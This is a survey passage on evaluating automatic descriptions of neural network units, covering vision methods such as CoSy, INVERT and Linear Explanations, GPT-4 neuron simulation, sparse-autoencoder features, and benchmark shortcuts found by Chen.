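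The choice of images can also make a good measure less reliable. To save effort, researchers sometimes compute the correlation on a sample in which half the images are the unit's strongest activators and half are random. With 25 of each, the score fell for only 60.3% of units in the extra-labels test. Having so many strong activations in the sample makes correlation behave more like recall.

### CoSy and INVERT

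*CoSy*, short for "concept synthesis", approaches the problem from the label instead of the top images. It compares a unit's responses to 50 pictures generated from the label with its responses to ordinary photographs, called controls. The unit's activation map, averaged over all positions, gives one number per image. One score is the AUC, with the generated pictures as the images that fit the label. The other is the mean activation difference:

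$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{generated}} - \bar{a}_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

A MAD of 2 means that the generated pictures activate the unit, on average, two standard deviations more than ordinary photographs do.

Testing a description with generated pictures only works if the pictures resemble real photographs. CoSy compared two image generators and five prompt wordings on 50 ImageNet classes. Detailed prompts for a close-up gave the most realistic objects, while a simple "photo of" worked better for scenes. Four classifiers responded slightly more strongly to the generated pictures than to real photographs of the same class, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

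CoSy also tested 50 output units in each of the four classifiers. Correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. CoSy can thus distinguish a correct label from a random one. The test didn't include nearly correct labels, such as "dalmatian" for a dog unit, which the AUC handles badly.

INVERT, one of the methods that CoSy compares, also picks its labels by AUC. It needs only probing images with class labels, not masks or a second neural network. For each unit, it finds the class label that best separates the images that activate the unit from the rest. It can also combine labels with logical operators, like the formulas of Mu and Andreas. Its descriptions are easy to verify but can't include anything the dataset's labels leave out.

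These are the averages for 50 random units in the second-to-last layer of each network, with the AUC first and the MAD second:

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
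| DenseNet, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN scores lowest in every comparison. On the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, pictures made from its labels activated the units slightly less than ordinary photographs did. Some of its labels, such as "nothing" and "similar patterns", are impossible to draw, which lowers its score, but they would also be little help to a human reader. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are close on most networks, and their order depends on the measure. INVERT has the higher AUC on four networks, as expected, since it maximises AUC. CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD on all four convolutional networks. The two methods differ most clearly on the two transformers, where each does better on one.

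CoSy can't simply switch to a stricter measure, because the controls for the label "dog" include ordinary photographs of dogs that nobody has labeled as such. IoU or correlation would count these photographs as examples without dogs and give the correct label a low score. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that using generated pictures always leaves some labels missing, and that measures unaffected by missing labels are desirable in this situation, though inadequate on their own. MAIA's test with generated pictures has the same weakness, although its shared pool of prompts reduces it.

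They suggest generating pictures from the label to test whether they activate the unit, and also asking people whether the label fits the images that activate it. Alternatively, a second model could estimate whether each control photograph shows the concept.

### Linear Explanations

Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2024, describes a unit's entire range with a weighted sum of concepts:

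$$\hat{a}(x) = w_1 c_1(x) + w_2 c_2(x) + \dots + w_m c_m(x)$$

Here $c_j(x)$ is the degree to which image $x$ shows concept $j$, and $\hat{a}(x)$ is the predicted activation. The method chooses a few concepts and weights so that the predictions match the unit's real activations as closely as possible. For example, the unit for trains and invertebrates might get 0.8 × "train" + 0.5 × "invertebrate" (invented numbers), which means that it responds to both, but more strongly to trains. A label based on the top images might mention only trains, and a logical formula, "train OR invertebrate", would leave out the difference in strength.

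One version of the method uses a dataset's own labels to determine which concepts an image shows. The other estimates this with SigLIP, a model that compares images with text as CLIP does. Either version can also return only the single best concept, which allows a fair comparison with methods that produce one label.

### Correlation scores for the main methods

*Beyond Top Activations* compares the methods by simulation, which means using a description to predict a unit's activations on new images. SigLIP estimates how clearly each of 10,000 images shows the described concept, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's real activations. These are the averages for single-concept descriptions of units in late layers of two ImageNet classifiers:

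| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Linear Explanations (dataset labels) | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.297 |

All of these scores are low. A squared correlation is the share of variation that a linear prediction accounts for, so even the best ResNet-50 score, 0.241, corresponds to only about 6% of the variation in activation from image to image. Some units have much better descriptions. One unit in the transformer seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, and descriptions of units like it reached correlations above 0.5 in a related crowd study.

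Network dissection and MILAN need an activation map, which the neurons in the transformer column don't have. Their scores there, 0.034 and 0.019, are therefore poor evidence of how they would perform on networks they were designed for.

On ResNet-50, the methods that use language models did worse than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which only choose descriptions from lists. Describing every unit in the layer takes about five minutes with CLIP-Dissect, compared with about 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and about 255 hours with MAIA, which both use language models. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the language-model methods' low scores to their focus on strong activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and to uneven quality. MAIA produced the best description of some units, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but for others it returned phrases like "Undetermined Selectivity".

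Longer descriptions did better. With several concepts per unit, the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations scored 0.377 on ResNet-50 and 0.349 on the transformer. It used an average of 4.7 concepts for a ResNet-50 unit and 1.8 for a transformer neuron, and the gain over a single concept was larger on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 units seem to have more separate roles, so a label that covers only their top images leaves out more.

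*Beyond Top Activations* suggests that Linear Explanations leads because it is the only method in the comparison that optimises its descriptions for the whole range of activations. But covering weak activations is evidently not enough unless the description also tells them apart from strong ones. La Rosa and colleagues also cover the whole range, with a separate formula for each of five activation ranges, yet their formulas scored only 0.151 on ResNet-50. Their search maximises overlap within each range and does not make the five formulas work together to predict activations. Default labels such as "black OR blue OR grey" for the lowest ranges probably add noise too.

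### A crowd study beyond the top images

*Beyond Top Activations* checks these results with a crowd study that also estimates correlations. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a label with 15 images and selected those that showed the concept, without being told how strongly each image activated the unit. The version published at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, has different figures from the earlier *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

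The main obstacle was cost, since judging one label on all 50,000 probing images with three raters per image would cost about $600. A small random sample would be cheaper but nearly useless for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show dalmatians, a random sample of 180 will usually contain none, so it can't be used to estimate how a unit responds to dalmatians.

The researchers solved this with importance sampling. They showed raters more of the images that matter most for the correlation, which are those where the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept are both far from their averages. They then gave each of these images less weight in the result. An image that is 200 times as likely to enter the sample as it would be by chance counts for one two-hundredth as much, so the over-representation cancels out on average.

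SigLIP may miss some examples of the concept, so a fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over all images to give each one some chance of being chosen. Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

Raters also make mistakes. The study estimates that they gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time, compared with about 13% in the earlier version. Instead of taking a majority vote, the researchers combined three answers with a prior, an initial estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. In one analysis the prior was 5% for every image. In the other it came from SigLIP's estimate for that image. The choice matters a great deal, as a calculation with the 23% error rate shows:

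| Raters who say the concept is present | Final probability with a prior of 5% | Final probability with a prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 1 of 3 | 2% | 73% |
| 2 of 3 | 15% | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 66% | 99.7% |

If SigLIP assigns a 90% probability that an image shows the concept, the concept probably counts as present even when two of the three raters say it is absent.

The study covered 100 units in each of the two networks, with 180 images per unit and label and three raters per image. It included the five methods that SigLIP's automated scoring had ranked highest, counting the two versions of Linear Explanations as one method. The 1,000 combinations of unit and label cost $2,160. These are the average correlations:

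| Method | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, 5% prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |

With the 5% prior, Describe-and-Dissect is practically tied on ResNet-50 with two simpler methods, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. It no longer has the large lead it had in ratings of the top ten images.

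### SigLIP as both method and judge

The leading version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, and the automated test uses the same SigLIP model to score them. If SigLIP misclassifies striped fabric as zebras, the method may label a stripe unit "zebra", and the test will then count images of striped fabric as zebras. Other methods benefit from SigLIP's errors only if they make the same ones. CLIP-Dissect may make some of them, since CLIP is a similar model.

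The automated scores for the version that uses dataset labels give some idea of how serious this is. On ResNet-50, that version scored 0.179, slightly below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, so only the SigLIP version leads there. Its lead could come from circularity or from a richer choice of concepts. On the transformer, the version with dataset labels scored 0.270, clearly ahead of every rival, which is harder to explain by circularity.

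The crowd study removes part of the problem. When SigLIP supplies the prior, Linear Explanations beats CLIP-Dissect on both networks, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002 and 0.004). With the 5% prior, the difference is no longer significant on either network (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for the transformer). On ResNet-50 the relative lead shrinks only from 33% to 24%, so noise may be the main reason the result missed significance. On the transformer it shrinks from 56% to 9%, as one would expect if SigLIP favoured its own labels.

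But other explanations are possible. MAIA doesn't use SigLIP, and its transformer score also fell by more than half when the prior changed. Raters agreed less about the transformer's labels than about ResNet-50's, which makes any real difference harder to detect. The significance tests also treated the methods' scores as independent samples, although every method described the same units. Comparing the scores unit by unit might have given a clearer answer.

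The researchers reply that Linear Explanations has the highest average however they combine the ratings, including by simple majority vote. This is true, but an average can be highest by chance. They also repeated the analysis with SigLIP 2 as the source of the prior and got almost the same results. This is only weak evidence against circularity, since SigLIP 2 is a successor to SigLIP and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

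SigLIP also helped to choose the images in both analyses, but this is less of a concern because the weights correct for the selection. In a simulation, importance sampling was slightly more accurate than random sampling, even for concepts that SigLIP could barely recognise.

Their best reply is a test in which SigLIP plays no part in the scoring. For each class in a new dataset, they found the ResNet-50 unit whose description was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well the unit's activation picked out images of that class:

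| Method | CIFAR-10 classes | CIFAR-100 classes | Places365 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations has the highest AUC each time, but its lead on Places365 is only 0.001. The same research group advises against using AUC alone, although here it is used to compare units for a fixed class rather than labels for a fixed unit.

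Linear Explanations has a more secure advantage over the language-model methods, scoring significantly higher than MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect on both networks even with the 5% prior. The near-tie with CLIP-Dissect matters more for the dispute over activations, because CLIP-Dissect uses only the 100 images that activate a unit most. A method can evidently find a single label that predicts the whole range of activations about as well as any other without using most of that range. The stronger argument for using all activations comes from descriptions with several concepts. Adding concepts raised the automated ResNet-50 score from 0.179 to 0.292 even for the version of Linear Explanations that chooses its concepts without SigLIP, though no crowd study has yet tested these longer descriptions.

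## What carried over into language-model explanation of neurons

*Beyond Top Activations* uses simulation, a test that researchers at OpenAI introduced for language models in May 2023. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then predict the neurons' activations from the descriptions.

### GPT-4 as explainer and simulator

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron in one of its feed-forward layers produces one number per token, so a passage of text gives a row of activations, much as an image gives an activation map. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and collected the ones that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received some of these excerpts with each token's activation, scaled to a whole number from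 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then read the explanation and some other passages without their activations. It predicted a value for each token, and the explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real values. Here is a single sentence with invented numbers:

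| | The | actor | praised | the | film | despite | rain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "films and entertainment" | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Predicted from "nouns" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.71 |

"Nouns" is a poor explanation of this neuron, but it loses points only on "rain".

Test passages were hard to choose because most neurons rarely activate, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. The researchers therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes from Bau's laboratory.

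They had a stricter test too, which measures whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones inside GPT-2. If $m(x)$ is the model's normal prediction of the next token, $s(x)$ the simulated activation of neuron $n$ and $\mu$ its average activation, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

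The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score is 1 if the simulated values leave GPT-2's predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the neuron's average. This test took too much compute to run widely. The researchers found correlation a reasonable substitute and used it for most results.

### Scores for 307,200 neurons

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, about one in 300. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the neurons with good scores were "not very interesting". People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

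Scores rose slowly with larger explainer models and fell steeply when the models being explained were larger than GPT-2 XL. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. MAIA's whole procedure, developed later, is built around this kind of revision.

OpenAI listed several limits of its neuron explanations. Some neurons may have no short description, and an explanation covers only what activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might cause the model to capitalise the next word or might count sentences. A high-scoring explanation could also fail on unfamiliar text because it describes only a correlation.

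*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations more strictly. It checked whether a neuron activates on all text that mentions the concept in its explanation and on no other text, and whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model processes that concept. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates on the first test, and their neurons showed little causal effect on the second.

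Simulation can give high scores to explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If an explanation mentions only "stop", the simulator will still predict activations on the top passages well. Only a passage such as "the bus stop" would expose the mistake, and a small random sample will seldom include one. The same problem arises in vision when a unit that responds only to dalmatians is labelled "dog".

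### What MILAN and CLIP-Dissect already had

| | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 15 image regions with the highest activations | one activation per image, mainly the top 100 images | top passages, with an activation for every token |
| Model that interprets it | captioner trained on human descriptions of units | ready-made CLIP model | ready-made language model |
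| Output | free text | an entry from a word list | free text |
| Correction for generic answers | weighted PMI | SoftWPMI | none in the basic procedure |
| Main test | similarity to human descriptions | class names of output units, human ratings | prediction of activations on other passages |

Most of the procedure therefore existed before 2023. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* had already used a neural network to turn a unit's strongest examples into free text. Oikarinen and Weng had shown that a ready-made model could interpret units without learning from human descriptions of them. GPT-4 was a ready-made model that could also write free text. It received more detailed evidence than MILAN's captioner, whose input showed only which regions were above the threshold.

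MILAN and CLIP-Dissect both penalise descriptions that would suit many units. Bills and colleagues had no similar correction, so GPT-4 could write a generic explanation with little penalty. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, noticed during the project that the explanations were too broad.

Simulation was the main new part. It resembles network dissection in one respect, since the pixels that people marked as "dog" serve as a prediction of where a dog unit should be active, and the IoU measures how good that prediction is. But network dissection works only for concepts someone has marked, while a simulator can use any sentence to predict where a unit will be active and how strongly. Simulation also needs no reference answer, which is important for hidden units because nobody knows their correct descriptions.

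### Direct influence or parallel invention

OpenAI may have taken the idea from vision research. The team certainly knew the field, as Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh had both worked on *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a study of units in CLIP. Later researchers also treat the vision and language work as a single tradition. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* lists MILAN as earlier work of the same kind, and Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes that unit description began in vision, naming network dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect.

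There is less evidence that the GPT-4 procedure was based on MILAN or CLIP-Dissect. The paper's contribution statement credits Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and William Saunders with simulation and scoring. None of its authors worked on MILAN or CLIP-Dissect, and the acknowledgements list nobody who did. The two most distinctive parts of MILAN, its dataset of human descriptions and its use of PMI, have no counterpart in the OpenAI paper.

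Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a similar method for text published in the same year by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues. A language model summarises the short phrases that most activate part of a network, then writes new text to fit the summary. The summary is scored by how much more this text activates the part than unrelated text does. On artificial modules with known functions, SASC found the right explanation 88% of the time. SASC is closer to Describe-and-Dissect than to simulation, and it suggests that several groups saw the same use for language models once they could summarise examples well.

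OpenAI's researchers inherited from vision research the habit of studying a unit through the examples that activate it most strongly. On this evidence, they probably developed the explainer and simulator independently rather than borrowing them directly.

The influence of language-model work on vision work is easier to trace. Sarah Schwettmann, MILAN's second author, co-led MAIA, and Evan Hernandez, Antonio Torralba and Jacob Andreas worked on both projects. Atkinson and Feucht present MAIA as an extension of the OpenAI project to images, image-editing tools and repeated experiments, with MILAN as the baseline. By 2024 the MILAN group was working on problems that the GPT-4 study had raised.

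### Simulation for vision sparse autoencoders

In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues brought simulation back to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describing features of sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP. They argue that older methods either need annotated concepts or give broad descriptions that aren't tied to a location. This is somewhat unfair to CLIP-Dissect, which needs only a word list, and to MILAN, whose captioner uses masks.

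Their method translates each picture into text. It divides the image into a 4-by-4 grid of patches, and a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describes the texture, shapes and colours in each. For each feature, the researchers took the ten images with the highest average activation. They gave Gemma, an open language model from Google, the patch captions and activations for five of these images, and it inferred the common concept. Gemma then received only the captions for the other five and for five random images, and predicted the activation of each patch. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over these 160 patches.

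Describe-and-Dissect had already given captions to a language model, but those captions described whole images or crops and didn't include activations. Here the language model can compare patches of one image and tell which ones the feature responds to.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested three types of autoencoder on three image collections:

| Type of autoencoder | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
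| Standard | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK (keeps a fixed number of features active) | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (selects features one at a time) | 0.28 to 0.43 |

In a control on one standard autoencoder, shuffling the captions among the patches lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry information about the features. A version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters scored 0.33, nearly as high as one with 12 billion, so the method takes fairly little compute.

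The method can produce low scores even for interpretable features. Captions omit much of what a patch shows, the explanations mostly used generic words, and the grid can cut an object into pieces that the captioner can't recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a low score comes from these errors or from a feature that is hard to interpret. They suggest that newer models could process the images directly.

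They also checked the scores against people in a very small study, in which sixteen participants explained and simulated two features. Gemma scored 0.66 on "branches" and 0.88 on "water", while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores and people's had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to close agreement.

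Different measures of interpretability rank autoencoders differently. The monosemanticity score reflects how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The autoencoder with the best monosemanticity score (0.106) had a simulation score of only 0.16, while the one with the best simulation score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001.

### Agent-written descriptions at Goodfire

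Cammarata later joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in November 2026 co-authored *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" by the role they play. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rarer one for tornadoes.

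They tested the descriptions in three main ways:

| Test | What a model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | decides whether the neuron will activate on a passage or whether the passage is random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | predicts strong activations token by token, which then replace the real ones | undoes 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off |
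| Input synthesis | writes text that should activate the neuron | stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

Detection against random text is a fairly easy test. The description "American places" would probably score well for the Colorado neuron, because few random passages mention American places. The test would need passages about Utah and Texas to show that "Colorado" is the more accurate description.

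The 73% figure is stronger evidence, because it measures whether the description captures something the model uses. The measurement resembles the test that OpenAI found too expensive in 2023. But the figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active, and it is a share of the damage that could be reversed, not of all the damage.

Input synthesis works like the image-generation tests of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, and it too can miss what a description leaves out. Text about Colorado could activate the neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus even if the description never mentioned tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues partly address this with another test, in which a model has to assign activations to the right mode.

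These results look far better than those of 2023, but the two studies used different subject models, explainers and measures. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from better descriptions rather than easier tests or more interpretable neurons.

Anthropic (2026) made the test part of the training. In its natural language autoencoders, one language model turns a layer's activity into text and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The text describes the combined state of a layer instead of one neuron. Bills and colleagues had considered whether explanations might help a simulator through a hidden code that people can't read, and checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Training an autoencoder's two models together gives them more opportunity to develop such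 a code.

### Units or extracted features

Many researchers concluded after 2020 that most units are polysemantic and that a useful description has to start from something other than individual units. They explain this with superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern across many units. This works if few of the concepts are present at once, since the patterns then seldom interfere. Anthropic's researchers showed in the Transformer Circuits Thread that superposition can arise in small artificial networks when the useful concepts are rare in the training data. If real networks do the same, researchers have to extract the patterns, for example with a sparse autoencoder, before describing them.

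Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. To find combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain better, Bills and colleagues alternately rewrote the explanation and adjusted the combination to fit it. In one layer, the combinations had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. However, the search optimised this score directly, so it would find high-scoring combinations even where the model makes no special use of them. In vision, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's units with its principal components, the combinations of units that account for most of the variation in a layer. The components did better on two measures of completeness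 and in a user study.

Cammarata, who helped produce the field's early evidence, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread it. The essay is an informal working hypothesis. Its main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the standard test case for early work on vision units. When Cammarata and colleagues first studied it, almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and judges that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer are now easy to interpret.

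Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader units, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had units for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will force more unrelated concepts into the same unit. This is the most interesting result in the essay because the two theories differ on it.

In one published example, a network appeared to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog units. If this were superposition, later units would have to read the combination back out, and Cammarata found none that do. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to units gradually taking on neighbouring meanings. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished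 neuron's top passages would probably call them unrelated.

A neuron's "poles" are the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The comparable figure for the neurons studied in 2023 was 1.7% by the most generous measure.

The vision result shows that architecture can make units much easier to read. It is weaker evidence about networks already in use, since the retrained InceptionV1 is a new network. The result also relies on Cammarata's own judgements of what counts as interpretable. Mu and Andreas had judged almost a third of the units they examined to be polysemantic.

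Weak activations matter here too. Cammarata concedes that counting them adds to the things a neuron responds to, although the additions are usually related. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. La Rosa and colleagues also counted weak activations, and found that most units responded to unrelated things. Some of this conflict would disappear if both sides counted the same activations. A useful test would be to calculate correlation scores like those in *Beyond Top Activations*, over all images, for the retrained InceptionV1.

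Some language-model researchers have tried to avoid the question of whether the inputs that activate a neuron look related. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't rule out polysemanticity in the usual sense, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. For example, one neuron promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote a Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John", so it misses what connects the two cases. OpenAI had pointed out this limit in 2023.

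Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that researchers can trace a model's behaviour to a set of neurons as small as the equivalent set of sparse autoencoder features. This removes one practical reason for training an autoencoder first. Schwettmann, who worked on MILAN, co-wrote the paper and is again studying single units.

The argument that few neurons matter has already been disputed. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6's selected experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but larger models have so many more neurons that the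 number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The low share kept in Qwen3.6 may therefore be unusual, and it doesn't show whether the remaining neurons have simple descriptions.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has seen. A description that works on ordinary text may not help with that, which applies equally to descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

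Both sides can accept that some units need more than one description. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides such a neuron's behaviour into components and searches for the explanation that best predicts the activations in each, so it needs no new set of features. Linear Explanations similarly describes a vision unit with a weighted list of concepts.

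The evidence so far favours trying units first in networks where their strong activations are easy to read. It doesn't show that extracting features is unnecessary everywhere, and the low correlation scores for ResNet-50 are a reason for caution about relying on units in vision. Extraction also warrants caution, since Chiaburu and colleagues found that many of the extracted features were hard to describe too.

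### High scores without reading the explanation

Work on both vision networks and language models relies on automatic scores, and in October 2026 Chen showed that a simple rule can match or beat some of these scores without using the explanation. Chen's first example is "fuzzing", a test for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in language models. The test gives a language model an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, and the model classifies whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

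Neuronpedia, a public website of such features, stores 17-token test passages, cut so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle. The middle token is therefore nearly always marked in passages that should get a "yes". Chen tested the rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" on 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on "yes" and "no" passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

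Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks on the "no" passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score only 0.880. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and so doesn't depend on that part of the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

OpenAI's data from 2023 contain a different shortcut. The released files give each neuron's activations on its test passages, and they list the five passages that activate the neuron most before the random ones. On a sample of 400 neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest. This scored 0.227 on average, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't shown the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. But a simulator can evidently score well by predicting which passages activate the neuron, without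 predicting which words do.

Chen separates the two abilities with the formula

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' average activations. $\eta$ and $\hat\eta$ measure how much of the variation in the real and the predicted activations lies between passages. Chen ran a newer commercial model, Jev, on the same 400 neurons, and it beat GPT-4 by 0.037. The first term accounted for 0.027 of this lead, so Jev was mainly better at recognising the right passages and only slightly better at finding the right words in them.

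Published comparisons may still be right despite the shortcuts. Chen cut new passages at random positions for 49 features, which removes the clue from the middle token, and scored them with Jev. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the ranking of the features stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. With explanations shuffled among features, the score on the new passages was only 0.013, so Jev's scores do depend on the explanations. The test covers only one scoring model and one autoencoder, so other rankings might not hold up as well.

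Vision researchers had met a similar problem when the single word "depictions" outscored every real method on MILAN's dataset. In both cases, something that carried no information about the unit could score well on what seemed to be a measure of description quality. "Depictions" scored well because of how the benchmark compares wording, while Chen's rules do so because of how the test items were built. The vision results also undermined the rankings of methods more, since Describe-and-Dissect lost its lead over CLIP-Dissect once the evaluation included weaker activations.

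Shuffled explanations are a good control for both problems, because a constant description such as "depictions" would score the same after shuffling. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions instead, which shows that the captions matter but doesn't test the explanations separately. Their test also mixes five top images with five random ones, so a simulator could raise its score by recognising the top images without finding the right patches. Splitting their scores with Chen's formula would show how much of their best autoencoder's 0.43 depends on recognising images rather than patches.
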